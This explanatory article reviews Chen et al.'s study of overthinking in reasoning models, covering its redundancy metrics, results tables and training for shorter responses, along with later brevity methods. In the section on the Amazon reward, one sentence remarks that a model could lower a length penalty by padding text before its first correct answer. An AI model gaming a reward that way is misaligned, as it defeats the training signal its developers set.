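# "Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?": Chen et al. (2024) on overthinking in reasoning models

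## What did the paper study, and what does it mean by overthinking?

Some language models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, even when the question is trivial. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (December 2024), Chen, Xu and twelve colleagues at Tencent AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University call this overthinking and set out to measure and reduce it. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The model generated 901 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The correct answer, 5, had appeared by the 39th token, and the remaining 862 tokens contained twelve more solutions that all reached the same answer.

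The second solution splits the addition into smaller steps and, at 109 tokens, is nearly three times as long as the first. The third and fourth count objects. The fifth returns to smaller steps, and the sixth again simply states that 2 plus 3 equals 5. The seventh checks the sum by subtraction, the eighth sets up a simple equation, and the next two convert the numbers into binary and Roman numerals. The eleventh states the bare fact for a third time. In the last two, the model considers whether a special setting, such as modular arithmetic or a programming language, might change the result. Chen et al. calculate that only 4.3% of the response went towards reaching a correct answer.

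Like QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, overthought the same question. It used 936 tokens and produced eleven solutions. The first solution took 158 tokens because it began by considering what the numbers 2 and 3 represent. The model used apples, then fingers, then a number line, and its fifth solution added oranges to bananas.

Chen and colleagues report that, on this question, the reasoning models they compared used 1,953% more tokens on average than conventional models, which answer without extended thinking. That is about 20.5 times as many. At that ratio, a conventional model would use about 44 tokens where QwQ-32B-Preview used 901.

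This figure is for a single question and is extreme because a conventional model's answer to 2+3 is bound to be short. On the sets of school and competition problems in the December 2024 preprint, QwQ-32B-Preview used roughly three to four times as many tokens as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a conventional model from Meta. Very large ratios also occur in other tests of easy arithmetic. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) covers 53 models on 14 kinds of basic mathematics task. The reasoning models generated about 18 times as many tokens as the others, sometimes with lower accuracy.

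### Why models think at length

A language model generates text one token at a time and runs the network again for each token, so longer responses take more computation and more time. For many tasks, the extra computation is worthwhile. When a model writes out its intermediate steps (a chain of thought), each later step can build on the earlier ones, and the model does not have to produce the answer all at once. Researchers first elicited such steps by prompting ordinary models to work step by step. Developers now train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before the final answer, where the model can break a problem into parts, switch strategies and check the result.

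OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, made this approach famous, and for a while researchers called its imitators "o1-like" models. The approach increases test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers. Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. One is to search more widely, for example by sampling many responses to the same question and taking the majority answer. The other is to lengthen the thinking inside a single response, which is what o1 and its successors do and what the paper examines.

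At the end of 2024, the case for longer thinking looked strong. DeepSeek (2024) announced its preview model on 20 November with the slogan "Longer Reasoning, Better Performance". It showed the model's scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, rising steadily with the length of its thought. A week later, the Qwen team announced QwQ-32B-Preview and presented repeated self-examination as the source of its ability, comparing the model to a student who grows wiser by examining their own work (quoted in Willison, 2024, *QwQ*). The approach has since become common, and *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) describes long chains of thought as nearly a standard component of the best models.

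A gain in average accuracy does not show that every token contributes to it, and this is the gap that Chen and colleagues wanted to look into. Their question was whether the field was scaling test-time compute "efficiently and intelligently". Results in the December preprint show why one might doubt it. On competition mathematics QwQ-32B-Preview answered 92.8% of problems correctly, against 75.4% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 86.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a conventional model that specialises in mathematics. On elementary word problems the three models scored 96.2%, 95.6% and 96.3%. Extended thinking seems to have bought a good deal on the hard problems and next to nothing on the easy ones, where QwQ-32B-Preview still wrote several times as much text as either of the others. (The three models differ in size and training as well as in how long they think, so the comparison is only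 suggestive.)

Other researchers had already tried to reduce computation. Some stated a token budget in the prompt, some stopped sampling early once the answers agreed, and some predicted a question's difficulty and allocated computation accordingly. According to Chen and colleagues, all of that work was on conventional models, whose chains of thought are much shorter. They also wanted the model itself to learn when to stop, rather than have the user set a budget, and they later trained QwQ-32B-Preview on shorter versions of its own responses.

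### Solutions and overthinking

To measure repetition, Chen and colleagues count the solutions in a response, defining a solution as a part that explicitly contains an answer. In the 2+3 example, each of the thirteen solutions contains a 5. A solution can be incorrect or reuse an earlier method. A passage in which the model abandons an approach before reaching an answer does not count, however long it is. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B to divide each response into solutions, so every count in the paper depends on how accurately that model split the responses.

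The definition suits mathematics problems with short final answers, where a statement of the answer, such as "so the total is 5", is easy to spot. It would be harder to apply to an essay or legal advice, and Chen et al. do not try to.

Chen and colleagues define overthinking loosely, and their definition changed slightly between versions. In the preprint's introduction, it means spending excessive computation on questions that are exceptionally simple or whose answer is already evident. A few pages later, they apply the term to any inefficient use of generated tokens. In the conference version (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model overthinks when it generates redundant solutions that contribute minimally to accuracy and diversity (variety of method). On their conference poster, they call the extra solutions "redundant, homogeneous".

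The later wording is more useful because it does not require deciding beforehand which questions are simple. It also distinguishes overthinking from length. A 5,000-token response that works through one difficult proof and then stops contains no redundant solution, while a 200-token response that solves a sum four times in the same way contains three. Some papers that cite Chen and colleagues lose this distinction. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), for instance, initially defines overthinking by the length of the generated text and lists their paper among the precedents for that definition.

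Chen et al. include variety of method in their definition because they anticipated the objection that extra solutions can be useful. A teacher may want a pupil to solve an easy problem in three ways, because each can deepen the pupil's understanding. By that standard, the subtraction check in the 2+3 response has some value even though the model had already found the answer, but the second round of counting objects has none. Chen et al. therefore judge later solutions by whether they help the model reach a correct answer and whether they bring in a new approach.

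Overthinking in this sense means wasted computation, not error. QwQ-32B-Preview's answer to 2+3 was correct throughout. The lay summary of *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* on the conference website describes the harm as a large increase in the cost of running the model, with little effect on accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that the returns from additional reasoning shrink substantially as the budget grows. It uses "overthinking" for a worse problem, in which extended reasoning is associated with the model abandoning a correct answer. Anyone comparing studies has to check which meaning is intended, because a model can waste many tokens without ever changing its answer.

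Chen and colleagues base their definition on the view that good reasoning involves both accuracy and a level of complexity that fits the problem. They don't argue for this view at length, and it needs little defense for 2+3. But it is harder to say how much checking is appropriate when a first answer might be wrong.

### The test problems

The main experiments use three collections of mathematics problems, which the authors rank from easiest to hardest.

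ASDIV has 2,305 elementary-school word problems in English, each labeled by type and by grade level from 1 to 6. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 grade-school word problems. Most require a short sequence of elementary calculations, and a middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. MATH500 has 500 problems from high-school competitions in seven subjects, including algebra and number theory. Their difficulty ranges from level 1, which corresponds to the easier questions in a contest for younger pupils, to level 5, which corresponds to problems like those in the AIME.

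The conventional models' scores support the ranking. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for example, answered 95.6% of ASDIV, 92.6% of GSM8K and 75.4% of MATH500 correctly. The five difficulty levels within MATH500 also let the authors compare easy and hard problems from a single source, which is cleaner than comparing collections that differ in style as well as difficulty.

Chen and colleagues added two harder tests for the model they trained to write less, to see whether it could still handle problems that need long reasoning. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues assembled the other test, AIME90, from 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, because a single year has only 30.

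### The models and the three versions of the paper

Counting solutions requires access to the whole chain of thought, and OpenAI hid o1's. That left two models at the time of the first preprint, both only weeks old. Alibaba had released QwQ-32B-Preview in late November 2024 under an open licence, so anyone could download it, run it without limit and train it further. DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, which the paper calls DeepSeek-R1-Preview, displayed its reasoning but was available only through a website. The free preview allowed 50 messages a day, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the launch.

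At that limit of 50 questions a day, one pass through MATH500 takes ten days, while GSM8K would take nearly four weeks and ASDIV more than six weeks. The first version of the study, a December 2024 preprint, therefore reports results for DeepSeek's model only on MATH500, and its findings about the easiest problem sets come from QwQ-32B-Preview.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the full DeepSeek-R1, a larger model than the preview, with weights that anyone could download and use, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* describes. The authors replaced the preview with this model, and their second preprint, in February 2025, reports its results on all three main test sets. This makes the general claim more credible, because a pattern on easy problems in two models from different companies is harder to attribute to a quirk of one company's training, though two is still a small number of models.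 The training experiments still used only QwQ-32B-Preview.

The third version appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held from 13 to 19 July 2025. Chen and colleagues released their code with it and changed the subtitle from "On the Overthinking of o1-Like LLMs" to "On the Overthinking of Long Reasoning Models". The old subtitle had become dated within half a year, because long reasoning models were now a category of their own rather than imitations of one OpenAI product.

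The models are also dated. QwQ-32B-Preview was an experimental release. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, notes on its *Qwen* page that the model tends to reason in circles and produce long responses without reaching a conclusion. Some of the overthinking measured in the paper may therefore be due to flaws in an early preview. Its successor, QwQ-32B, came out in March 2025, and Willison (2025) reported in *QwQ-32B* that the Qwen team considered its performance on par with DeepSeek-R1's. No provider on OpenRouter has served the preview model since 23 October 2025.

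## How much of the models' thinking was redundant?

Chen and colleagues devised two measures of redundancy. By these measures, roughly half of an average response from QwQ-32B-Preview or DeepSeek-R1 came after the first correct answer, and about a third of the response repeated a method the model had already used. These fractions apply to school mathematics and depend on labels that other language models supplied.

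### From a response to a score

Llama-3.3-70B first splits the response into solutions. Chen et al. then find the earliest solution with a correct answer and count the tokens up to that point. Separately, OpenAI's GPT-4o groups the solutions to each problem by reasoning strategy. Under its prompt, two solutions can count as different if their methods are fundamentally unlike (algebra and geometry, say), their intermediate steps vary significantly, their assumptions differ, one applies to a broader class of problems, or one is much simpler or more complex than the rest. The last criterion is generous, because a model that solved a problem briefly and then repeated the same method at length could be credited with a new strategy.

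Outcome efficiency is the average share of a response that the model used to reach its first correct answer:

$$\xi_O = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_1\frac{F_1}{T_1}+\sigma_2\frac{F_2}{T_2}+\dots+\sigma_N\frac{F_N}{T_N}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of problems in the test set. For problem $i$, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in the whole response, and $F_i$ is the number up to and including the first correct solution. The factor $\sigma_i$ is 1 if at least one solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise, so a failed response adds nothing to the sum. For 2+3, the first solution was correct and took 39 of the 901 tokens, giving a value of 4.3%.

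Process efficiency is the average share of a response that belongs to solutions with a new strategy:

$$\xi_P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{D_i}{T_i}, \qquad D_i=\sum_{m=1}^{M_i}\tau_i^m\,T_i^m$$

$M_i$ is the number of solutions in response $i$, and $T_i^m$ is the number of tokens in the $m$-th solution. The factor $\tau_i^m$ is 1 if that solution uses a strategy that no earlier solution used, and 0 otherwise. $D_i$ is therefore the total number of tokens in solutions that introduce a new strategy.

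GPT-4o sorted the thirteen solutions to 2+3 into seven strategies. For example, it grouped the three bare statements of the sum together and treated binary and Roman numerals as a single strategy of changing the number system. Only the first solution in each group counts, which leaves solutions 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 12. They are 39, 109, 39, 29, 29, 19 and 59 tokens long, which adds up to 323 of the 901 tokens, or 35.8%.

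Some of those groupings could easily have been different. For example, GPT-4o separated the check by subtraction from the check by a simple equation. If it had treated them as the same idea, 29 fewer tokens would have counted toward process efficiency, lowering it to 32.6%.

The gap between 4.3% and 35.8% comes from the six solutions that used a new method after the model already had its answer. Process efficiency doesn't depend on correctness, so a wrong solution that uses a new method counts in full.

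### What the two models scored

The second preprint gives these results, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the conventional model for comparison. Solutions and tokens are averages per response.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Solutions | Tokens | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 95.6% | 1.0 | 166 | 95.6% | 100% |
| ASDIV | QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
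| ASDIV | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.6% | 1.0 | 220 | 92.6% | 100% |
| GSM8K | QwQ-32B-Preview | 94.8% | 3.1 | 773 | 50.7% | 67.6% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 1,056 | 48.9% | 62.0% |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 75.4% | 1.0 | 553 | 75.4% | 100% |
| MATH500 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

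(QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on ASDIV and MATH500 is a fraction of a point higher here than in the December figures quoted earlier.)

The thirteen solutions to 2+3 were far from typical. QwQ-32B-Preview produced two to four solutions for 76% to 80% of the problems, depending on the test set. DeepSeek-R1 did so for 59% to 63% and averaged about one more solution per response than QwQ. It was more accurate than QwQ on every test set. Its responses were also longer, and its efficiency was about the same.

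Most of the extra solutions came after the model had already found the answer. In more than 92% of responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. That first solution generally took up less than 60% of the response. On ASDIV, QwQ-32B-Preview's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7% of the response.

On their conference poster, Chen and colleagues put the share of correct first answers at more than 85%. Both figures can be true, but the lower one suggests that some model or test set in the later analysis fell short of 92%. Either way, later solutions supplied the first correct answer to a minority of the solved problems. Even a few percent matters when QwQ-32B-Preview leads Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by only 2.2 points on GSM8K.

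To see where repetition sets in, the authors calculated a "distinctness ratio" for each position in a response, meaning the share of second solutions, third solutions and so on that used a new strategy. The ratio dips at the second solution and recovers at the third. Reading the responses, the authors found that the second solution often rechecks the first by the same method, while the third tries something different. According to the poster, a second solution has only a 50% chance of introducing a new strategy. From the fourth solution onwards, the ratio is on average 11.5% lower than at the third.

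That later decline is harder to interpret than the dip. The authors calculate the ratio for fourth solutions, for example, using only responses with at least four solutions. The later positions therefore describe an unusual set of responses in which the model kept going, perhaps on problems that offer few different methods. This affects the dip at the second solution much less, since most responses have at least two solutions.

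### Do easy problems suffer most?

Chen and colleagues say that overthinking is particularly pronounced on simple problems, but comparing the number of solutions across whole test sets supports this only weakly. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.5 solutions on ASDIV, 3.2 on MATH500, and 3.1 on GSM8K, which lies between the other two in difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.5 on ASDIV and 4.3 on MATH500.

The difference is clearer between the levels within MATH500. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 solutions on levels 1 and 2 and 3.0 on levels 4 and 5, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9. Total tokens still rose with difficulty because each solution to a hard problem is much longer.

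Outcome efficiency, like the solution counts by level, suggests that the models' thinking was more redundant on easier problems. Both models scored below 50% on level 1, although that level has just 43 problems. From ASDIV to MATH500, outcome efficiency rises by about ten percentage points for QwQ-32B-Preview and about five for DeepSeek-R1. Lower accuracy on the harder sets would by itself reduce these scores, so the rise, if anything, understates how much redundancy fell. Process efficiency follows this pattern less closely, since DeepSeek-R1's lowest score is on GSM8K rather than ASDIV.

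EvalScope's *Evaluating the Thinking Efficiency of Models*, a guide to a software package for testing language models, found a steeper rise in efficiency with difficulty. It applies a simplified outcome efficiency to MATH500, dividing each chain of thought into small steps and using another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to find the earliest correct answer. As difficulty rose, DeepSeek-R1's efficiency went from 36% to 54%, and that of QwQ-32B, the successor to the preview model, from 31% to 49%. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table, because EvalScope leaves out the final write-up. But efficiency also rose with difficulty under a different judge and a different way of dividing the text, so the pattern is unlikely to come from Llama-3.3-70B's splitting alone.

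The poster also supports the claim with "solution density", the number of solutions per 1,000 tokens. This is poor evidence because solutions to easy problems are short, so more of them fit into 1,000 tokens whether or not any are redundant. From the averages in the table, QwQ-32B-Preview has a density of about 4.7 on ASDIV and 1.3 on MATH500, a ratio of roughly three and a half. Nearly all of that difference comes from response length, since the ratio would still have been above three if the model had written exactly three solutions to every problem. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which gives one solution and so cannot overthink in the paper's sense, has a higher density than QwQ-32B-Preview on both datasets, about 6.0 on ASDIV and 1.8 on MATH500.

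The other evidence supports a claim about proportions, but in absolute terms the model wastes more tokens on harder problems. About 57% of QwQ-32B-Preview's response to a solved ASDIV problem came after the first correct answer, or roughly 420 tokens. On MATH500 the share was closer to 44%, but the responses were more than three times as long, so the excess was about 1,050 tokens. (These figures are rough because they multiply one average by another.) The model seems to do more checking on harder problems, though the amount of checking grows more slowly than the length of the solution. Although the easy problems make more striking examples, a company trying to cut its computing bill would save more per question on the competition problems.

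In *The Price of a Second Thought*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2025) criticize token-efficiency evaluations partly for neglecting problem difficulty. Chen and colleagues do break their results down by difficulty, but neither formula accounts for how much thinking a problem needs. The same 50% score can therefore result from a needless recount of apples or a sensible check of a hard geometry problem.

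### Limits of the two measures

Outcome efficiency depends on both accuracy and how much of each response comes after the first correct answer. A model scores 60% if it solves 60% of the problems and always stops at the first correct answer, or if it solves every problem but uses 40% of each response for further solutions. For a conventional model with one solution per response, outcome efficiency equals accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct therefore scores 75.4% on MATH500, ahead of QwQ-32B-Preview's 52.3%, even though it solves 88 fewer of the 500 problems.

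Dividing outcome efficiency by accuracy gives a rough estimate of efficiency on solved problems alone. For QwQ-32B-Preview, it is about 43% on ASDIV, 56% on MATH500 and 87% on GPQA Diamond. The correction matters most for GPQA Diamond, where the model's raw outcome efficiency is about 51%, almost the same as on MATH500, but it solved only about 59% of the questions. Most of the shortfall from 100% came from wrong answers, and very little from continuing to generate text after a right one.

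The division is only approximate, because accuracy depends on the final answer, while $\sigma_i$ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct. A response that reaches the right answer and then switches to a wrong one is counted as inaccurate but still adds to outcome efficiency. Such responses make the corrected figures slightly too high.

A high score on a hard test does not prove that the model reasoned efficiently, either. Both formulas treat a solution as a single block, so neither penalizes wandering inside it. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, a study from largely the same group, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) count the "thoughts" within solutions. These are the separate lines of reasoning that a model takes up and drops on the way to an answer, often with a word like "alternatively". Models produce more thoughts but fewer solutions as MATH500 problems get harder.

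In one of the paper's examples, QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 thoughts within a single solution. The first thought, which ended at token 411, could have led to the right answer, but the model abandoned it, wrote about 7,270 more tokens and finished with a wrong guess. The response's outcome efficiency is zero, as it would be for any failure. If the last thought had happened to reach the right answer, outcome efficiency would have been 100%, because the response's only solution would have been correct. Process efficiency is 100% in either case.

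A related weakness of process efficiency is that a model can score 100% by never trying a second method, as every conventional model in the table does. The measure shows how little a model repeats itself, not how many approaches it explored. It also gives longer strategies more weight. The 109-token solution to 2+3 makes up a third of the 323 tokens that count as efficient, only because the model used so many words to break the sum into steps.

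Both measures average percentages over problems, so a short response counts as much as a long one. Suppose a model uses 50 of 100 tokens efficiently on one problem and 9,000 of 10,000 on another. Its average efficiency is 70%, although about 90% of all its tokens were efficient. For this reason an outcome efficiency of 50% does not mean that stopping at the first correct answer would halve the cost of running the model. (Nor could a model simply do so, since it does not know at the time that the answer is correct.)

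The estimates also depend on labels that may be wrong. EvalScope warns that current models have difficulty finding the first correct step and that a judge's mistakes affect the efficiency score. Wang and colleagues checked their automatic judgements of whether a thought was correct against 90 cases with a known outcome, and about 82% agreed. The preprint on overthinking describes no such test for splitting responses into stated answers, which is probably the easier task, or for the grouping by GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping is expensive and hard to replicate, and they planned to move to an open model.

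Between the first preprint and the second, the outcome efficiency of Chen et al.'s trained model on MATH500 rose from 75.8% to 80.0%, while its average token count stayed exactly the same. Newly generated responses would almost certainly have had a different average length, so the authors most likely changed how they split or judged the old ones, or corrected the calculation. The 4.2-point shift is larger than the gap between GSM8K and MATH500 for either model in the table. Differences of a few points in these scores are therefore weak evidence, but an error of that size could not explain the gap between 42% and 96% on ASDIV.

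Later researchers have measured overthinking without dividing the text into solutions. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) takes 16 responses to each question and, at successive points in each response, prompts the model 16 times for its answer. These probes can detect that a model can answer correctly before it has written any answer, which Chen and colleagues' method cannot do. The study's overthinking ratio ranges from 41.1% to 74.4% across six models and also varies between responses from the same model to the same question.

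## Did training on shorter responses preserve accuracy?

Training on shorter responses largely preserved accuracy on school mathematics. After training, QwQ-32B-Preview used a little over half as many tokens as before and answered about as many questions correctly. The savings were smaller on harder tests, and those tests had too few questions to rule out a real loss in accuracy.

### Building the training pairs

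Chen and colleagues used self-training, in which a model learns from text it wrote. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write ten responses to each problem in PRM12K, a widely used mathematics dataset. They set the temperature, which controls how much the wording varies between attempts, to 1.0. They threw away every response with a wrong answer, then took the shortest of the rest as the example to prefer and the longest as the example to reject.

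The shortest of the ten attempts averaged 1,051 tokens and 2.5 solutions, and the longest averaged 2,259 tokens and 4.1 solutions. The model's ordinary response, produced by always picking the most likely next token, averaged 1,435 tokens. Chen et al. first tried this response as the rejected example because it is what a user would normally see. The longest response worked better, and they suspect this is because the contrast is clearer. Both responses in a pair reach the right answer, so the model learns from them about length and repetition rather than mathematics.

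They compared four ways of training on these examples:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) ignores the rejected response and makes the preferred one more probable.
- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the original model.
- Reasoning Preference Optimization (RPO) adds a term to DPO that stops the preferred response itself from becoming less probable.
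- Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the frozen copy and scores each response by its average log-probability per token.

SFT cut the average MATH500 response by only 2%, from 2,408 tokens to 2,360. RPO cut it to 2,016, DPO to 1,930 and SimPO to 1,872. SimPO also gave the shortest responses on ASDIV and GSM8K, so Chen and colleagues used it from then on, although DPO was more accurate on MATH500 in the December preprint (93.4% against SimPO's 92.4%).

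### How SimPO scores a response

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, were trying to make better chat models, not shorter responses. They objected to a mismatch in DPO, which trains on a ratio between two models' probabilities although only one of those models later writes the text. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs. SimPO trains on that average directly. Its loss is

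$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

$x$ is the problem, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $|y|$ a response's length in tokens. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole response. The constant $\beta$ scales the scores, $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the rejected one's, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

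Suppose the preferred response has 400 tokens and a total log-probability of −120, an average of −0.30 per token. The rejected response has 1,000 tokens and a total of −250, an average of −0.25. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, which are within the ranges that worked well for Meng and colleagues, the scores are −0.6 and −0.5. The preferred response's score is 0.1 lower when it should be 0.5 higher, so the expression in the inner brackets is −0.6 and the loss is about 1.04. If training moves the averages to −0.20 and −0.50, the scores become −0.4 and −1.0, and the loss falls to about 0.64.

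Dividing by length makes the loss useful here. Without it, the short response would have started far ahead, with a total log-probability of −120 against −250, merely because it has fewer tokens. The loss would have been close to zero, and the model would have learned almost nothing from the pair. Meng and colleagues worried more about the opposite case, in which the preferred response is longer and the model has to inflate its probability to compensate. No term in the formula rewards brevity, so the model's responses get shorter only because the preferred examples are short.

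### Cutting the examples shorter

Even the shortest correct responses still contained 2.5 solutions on average, so Chen and colleagues also tried cutting off the end. They compared three places to cut:

- First-Correct Solutions (FCS) stops after the first correct solution. The resulting examples average 681 tokens and 1.1 solutions.
- FCS+Reflection continues to the second correct solution, for an average of 879 tokens and 1.9 solutions.
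- Greedily Diverse Solutions keeps adding solutions for as long as each one brings a new method, for an average of 857 tokens and 1.6 solutions.

Under each rule, Chen et al. used the shortest result from the ten samples. They added the second correct solution because they feared that a model trained on FCS would go back to answering once and never checking, like a conventional model. A second solution often repeats the method of the first, so they designed the diverse version to fix that.

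The FCS examples average 1.1 solutions, so the first answer was already right in nearly all of them. The second solution in FCS+Reflection therefore almost always confirms the first. The training data contains many examples of checking, but probably few in which the check catches a mistake.

The second preprint gives these results for SimPO on MATH500:

| Preferred example | Tokens in the example | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
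|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Shortest response | 1,051 | 92.4% | 1,872 |
| FCS | 681 | 91.0% | 1,016 |
| FCS+Reflection | 879 | 92.8% | 1,331 |

First-Correct Solutions (FCS) saved the most tokens but lost the most accuracy. Chen and colleagues concluded that hard problems need some reflection and made FCS+Reflection their standard method. Greedily Diverse Solutions used 1,286 tokens, slightly fewer than FCS+Reflection, but was a point less accurate in the December preprint.

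The experiment provides only weak evidence that the model needs the check. The gap between 91.0% and 92.8% is nine questions out of 500. Each score has a standard error of a little over one point, so a gap this size could easily be chance. On ASDIV and GSM8K, the December results for FCS and FCS+Reflection are within 0.3 points of each other. Keeping one check, which adds about 315 tokens per competition problem, still seems a sensible precaution.

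### Do the results support the claims?

The December preprint has before-and-after results for FCS+Reflection on five test sets:

| Test set | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 2,305 | 96.2% | 96.6% | 742 | 382 | 48.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.3% | 95.1% | 773 | 417 | 46.1% |
| MATH500 | 500 | 92.8% | 93.2% | 2,408 | 1,331 | 44.7% |
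| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 58.6% | 59.1% | 3,098 | 2,086 | 32.7% |
| AIME90 | 90 | 37.8% | 37.8% | 5,880 | 5,070 | 13.8% |

Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that the method cuts tokens on MATH500 by 48.6%, but their results give 44.7%. The 48.6% figure is for ASDIV. They also report that SimPO with the shortest responses saves 21.8% of tokens on GSM8K, while the token counts give 28.3%. Neither error changes the conclusion, but readers are most likely to repeat the 48.6% figure.

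The savings shrink as the problems get harder. On AIME90, the trained model wrote an average of 1.6 solutions instead of 2.6 but still used 86% as many tokens as before. This is desirable in a method that removes repetition, because a larger share of the response to a hard problem goes into finding the answer. But the headline saving does not carry over to the problems for which people most need a reasoning model.

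In the December preprint, no accuracy score fell. In the February version, the trained model scored slightly below the untrained model on three tests: 92.8% against 93.0% on MATH500, 59.1% against 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, and 43.3% against 46.7% on AIME 2024, which replaced the earlier 90-problem set. Each of these losses is a single question. The AIME drop looks larger because that test has only 30 questions, so 13 correct answers instead of 14 lowers the score by 3.3 points. This difference is too small to show whether training harmed accuracy. The December preprint's improvement on the easiest MATH500 problems, from 97.7% to 100%, is also a single question, out of 43.

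Each MATH500 score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the true loss could be two or three points. ASDIV and GSM8K are much larger, so a loss of more than a point or two is unlikely on those. The claim that training on shorter responses preserves accuracy is therefore well supported for elementary problems, plausible for school competition problems, and mostly untested beyond those.

In the first preprint, Chen and colleagues named two further limits. They had trained only one model and used only one training set. They planned to try larger sets, with perhaps a million problems, and wrote that their work "does not solve the overthinking issue".

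In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) later tested FCS+Reflection with SimPO on two other models, both small and distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its responses). They used a different training set of 40,000 problems and tested on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024. The method shortened responses by an average of 16.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 28.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model, while average accuracy fell by 0.8 and 0.9 points, respectively. The largest losses, 1.8 and 1.6 points, were on GSM8K, the easiest of the three tests.

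Zhang and colleagues used the method as a baseline for their own, so they had little reason to tune it, and smaller models may have less unneeded reasoning to cut. They also ran plain DPO with the shortest correct response, uncut, as the preferred example. This shortened responses by 17.5% and 29.5% on the two models, slightly more than FCS+Reflection, and accuracy was slightly better too, so choosing carefully where to cut gave no benefit in their tests. Their own method, which trains a model to skip thinking on problems that seem easy, shortened responses by 53% and 40% and raised accuracy by more than two points.

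### Later ways of training for brevity

Most later work replaces fixed pairs with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new responses during training and a program rewards the good ones. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average.

Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues at Amazon based a reward on the idea behind outcome efficiency in *Correct, Concise and Complete*. If a correct response has $T$ tokens and its first correct answer ends at token $F$, they subtract $(T-F)/T$ from its reward. This is one minus the response's outcome efficiency, so the thirteen-solution response to 2+3 would lose 0.957. Wrong responses get no length penalty, and neither do responses that correct an early mistake and then stop. A model could in principle reduce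 the penalty by padding the text before its first correct answer, since only the proportion counts, but total length fell in practice.

Rakotonirina and colleagues trained only on mathematics, after a round of supervised fine-tuning, and tested on seven benchmarks that also covered science, code, common sense and long documents. The more aggressive of their two versions shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by about 29% and lowered its average accuracy from 69.9% to 68.7%. (The abstract gives the loss as 1.6 points, but the results table gives 1.2.) Qwen3-32B's responses became 40% shorter, and its accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Responses shortened most on MATH500, by 50%, and by only 8% to 14% on code and long documents. The trained models also checked their answers by a different method less often, which the researchers think may have affected performance. The reward works only when a program can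 find a known answer in the text, so it does not extend to open-ended tasks.

*Anti-Length Shift* starts by investigating why models overthink. It tracked questions that the model could already answer correctly every time. GRPO gives no learning signal on such questions because every response in the group earns the same reward. Yet the model's responses to them kept getting longer during training, and used words such as "wait" and "however" more often. The paper proposes that hard questions teach the model to hesitate and check, and that this habit then spreads to easy ones.

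Dynamic Outlier Truncation acts only when all 32 responses in a group are correct. It cuts any response that is more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average and scores it again. A response cut before its final answer counts as wrong, so the model learns to avoid extreme length on questions it already answers correctly. Truncation affected fewer than 0.5% of responses. On AIME 2024, the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses fell by 78%, from 15,498 tokens to 3,342, while its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%.

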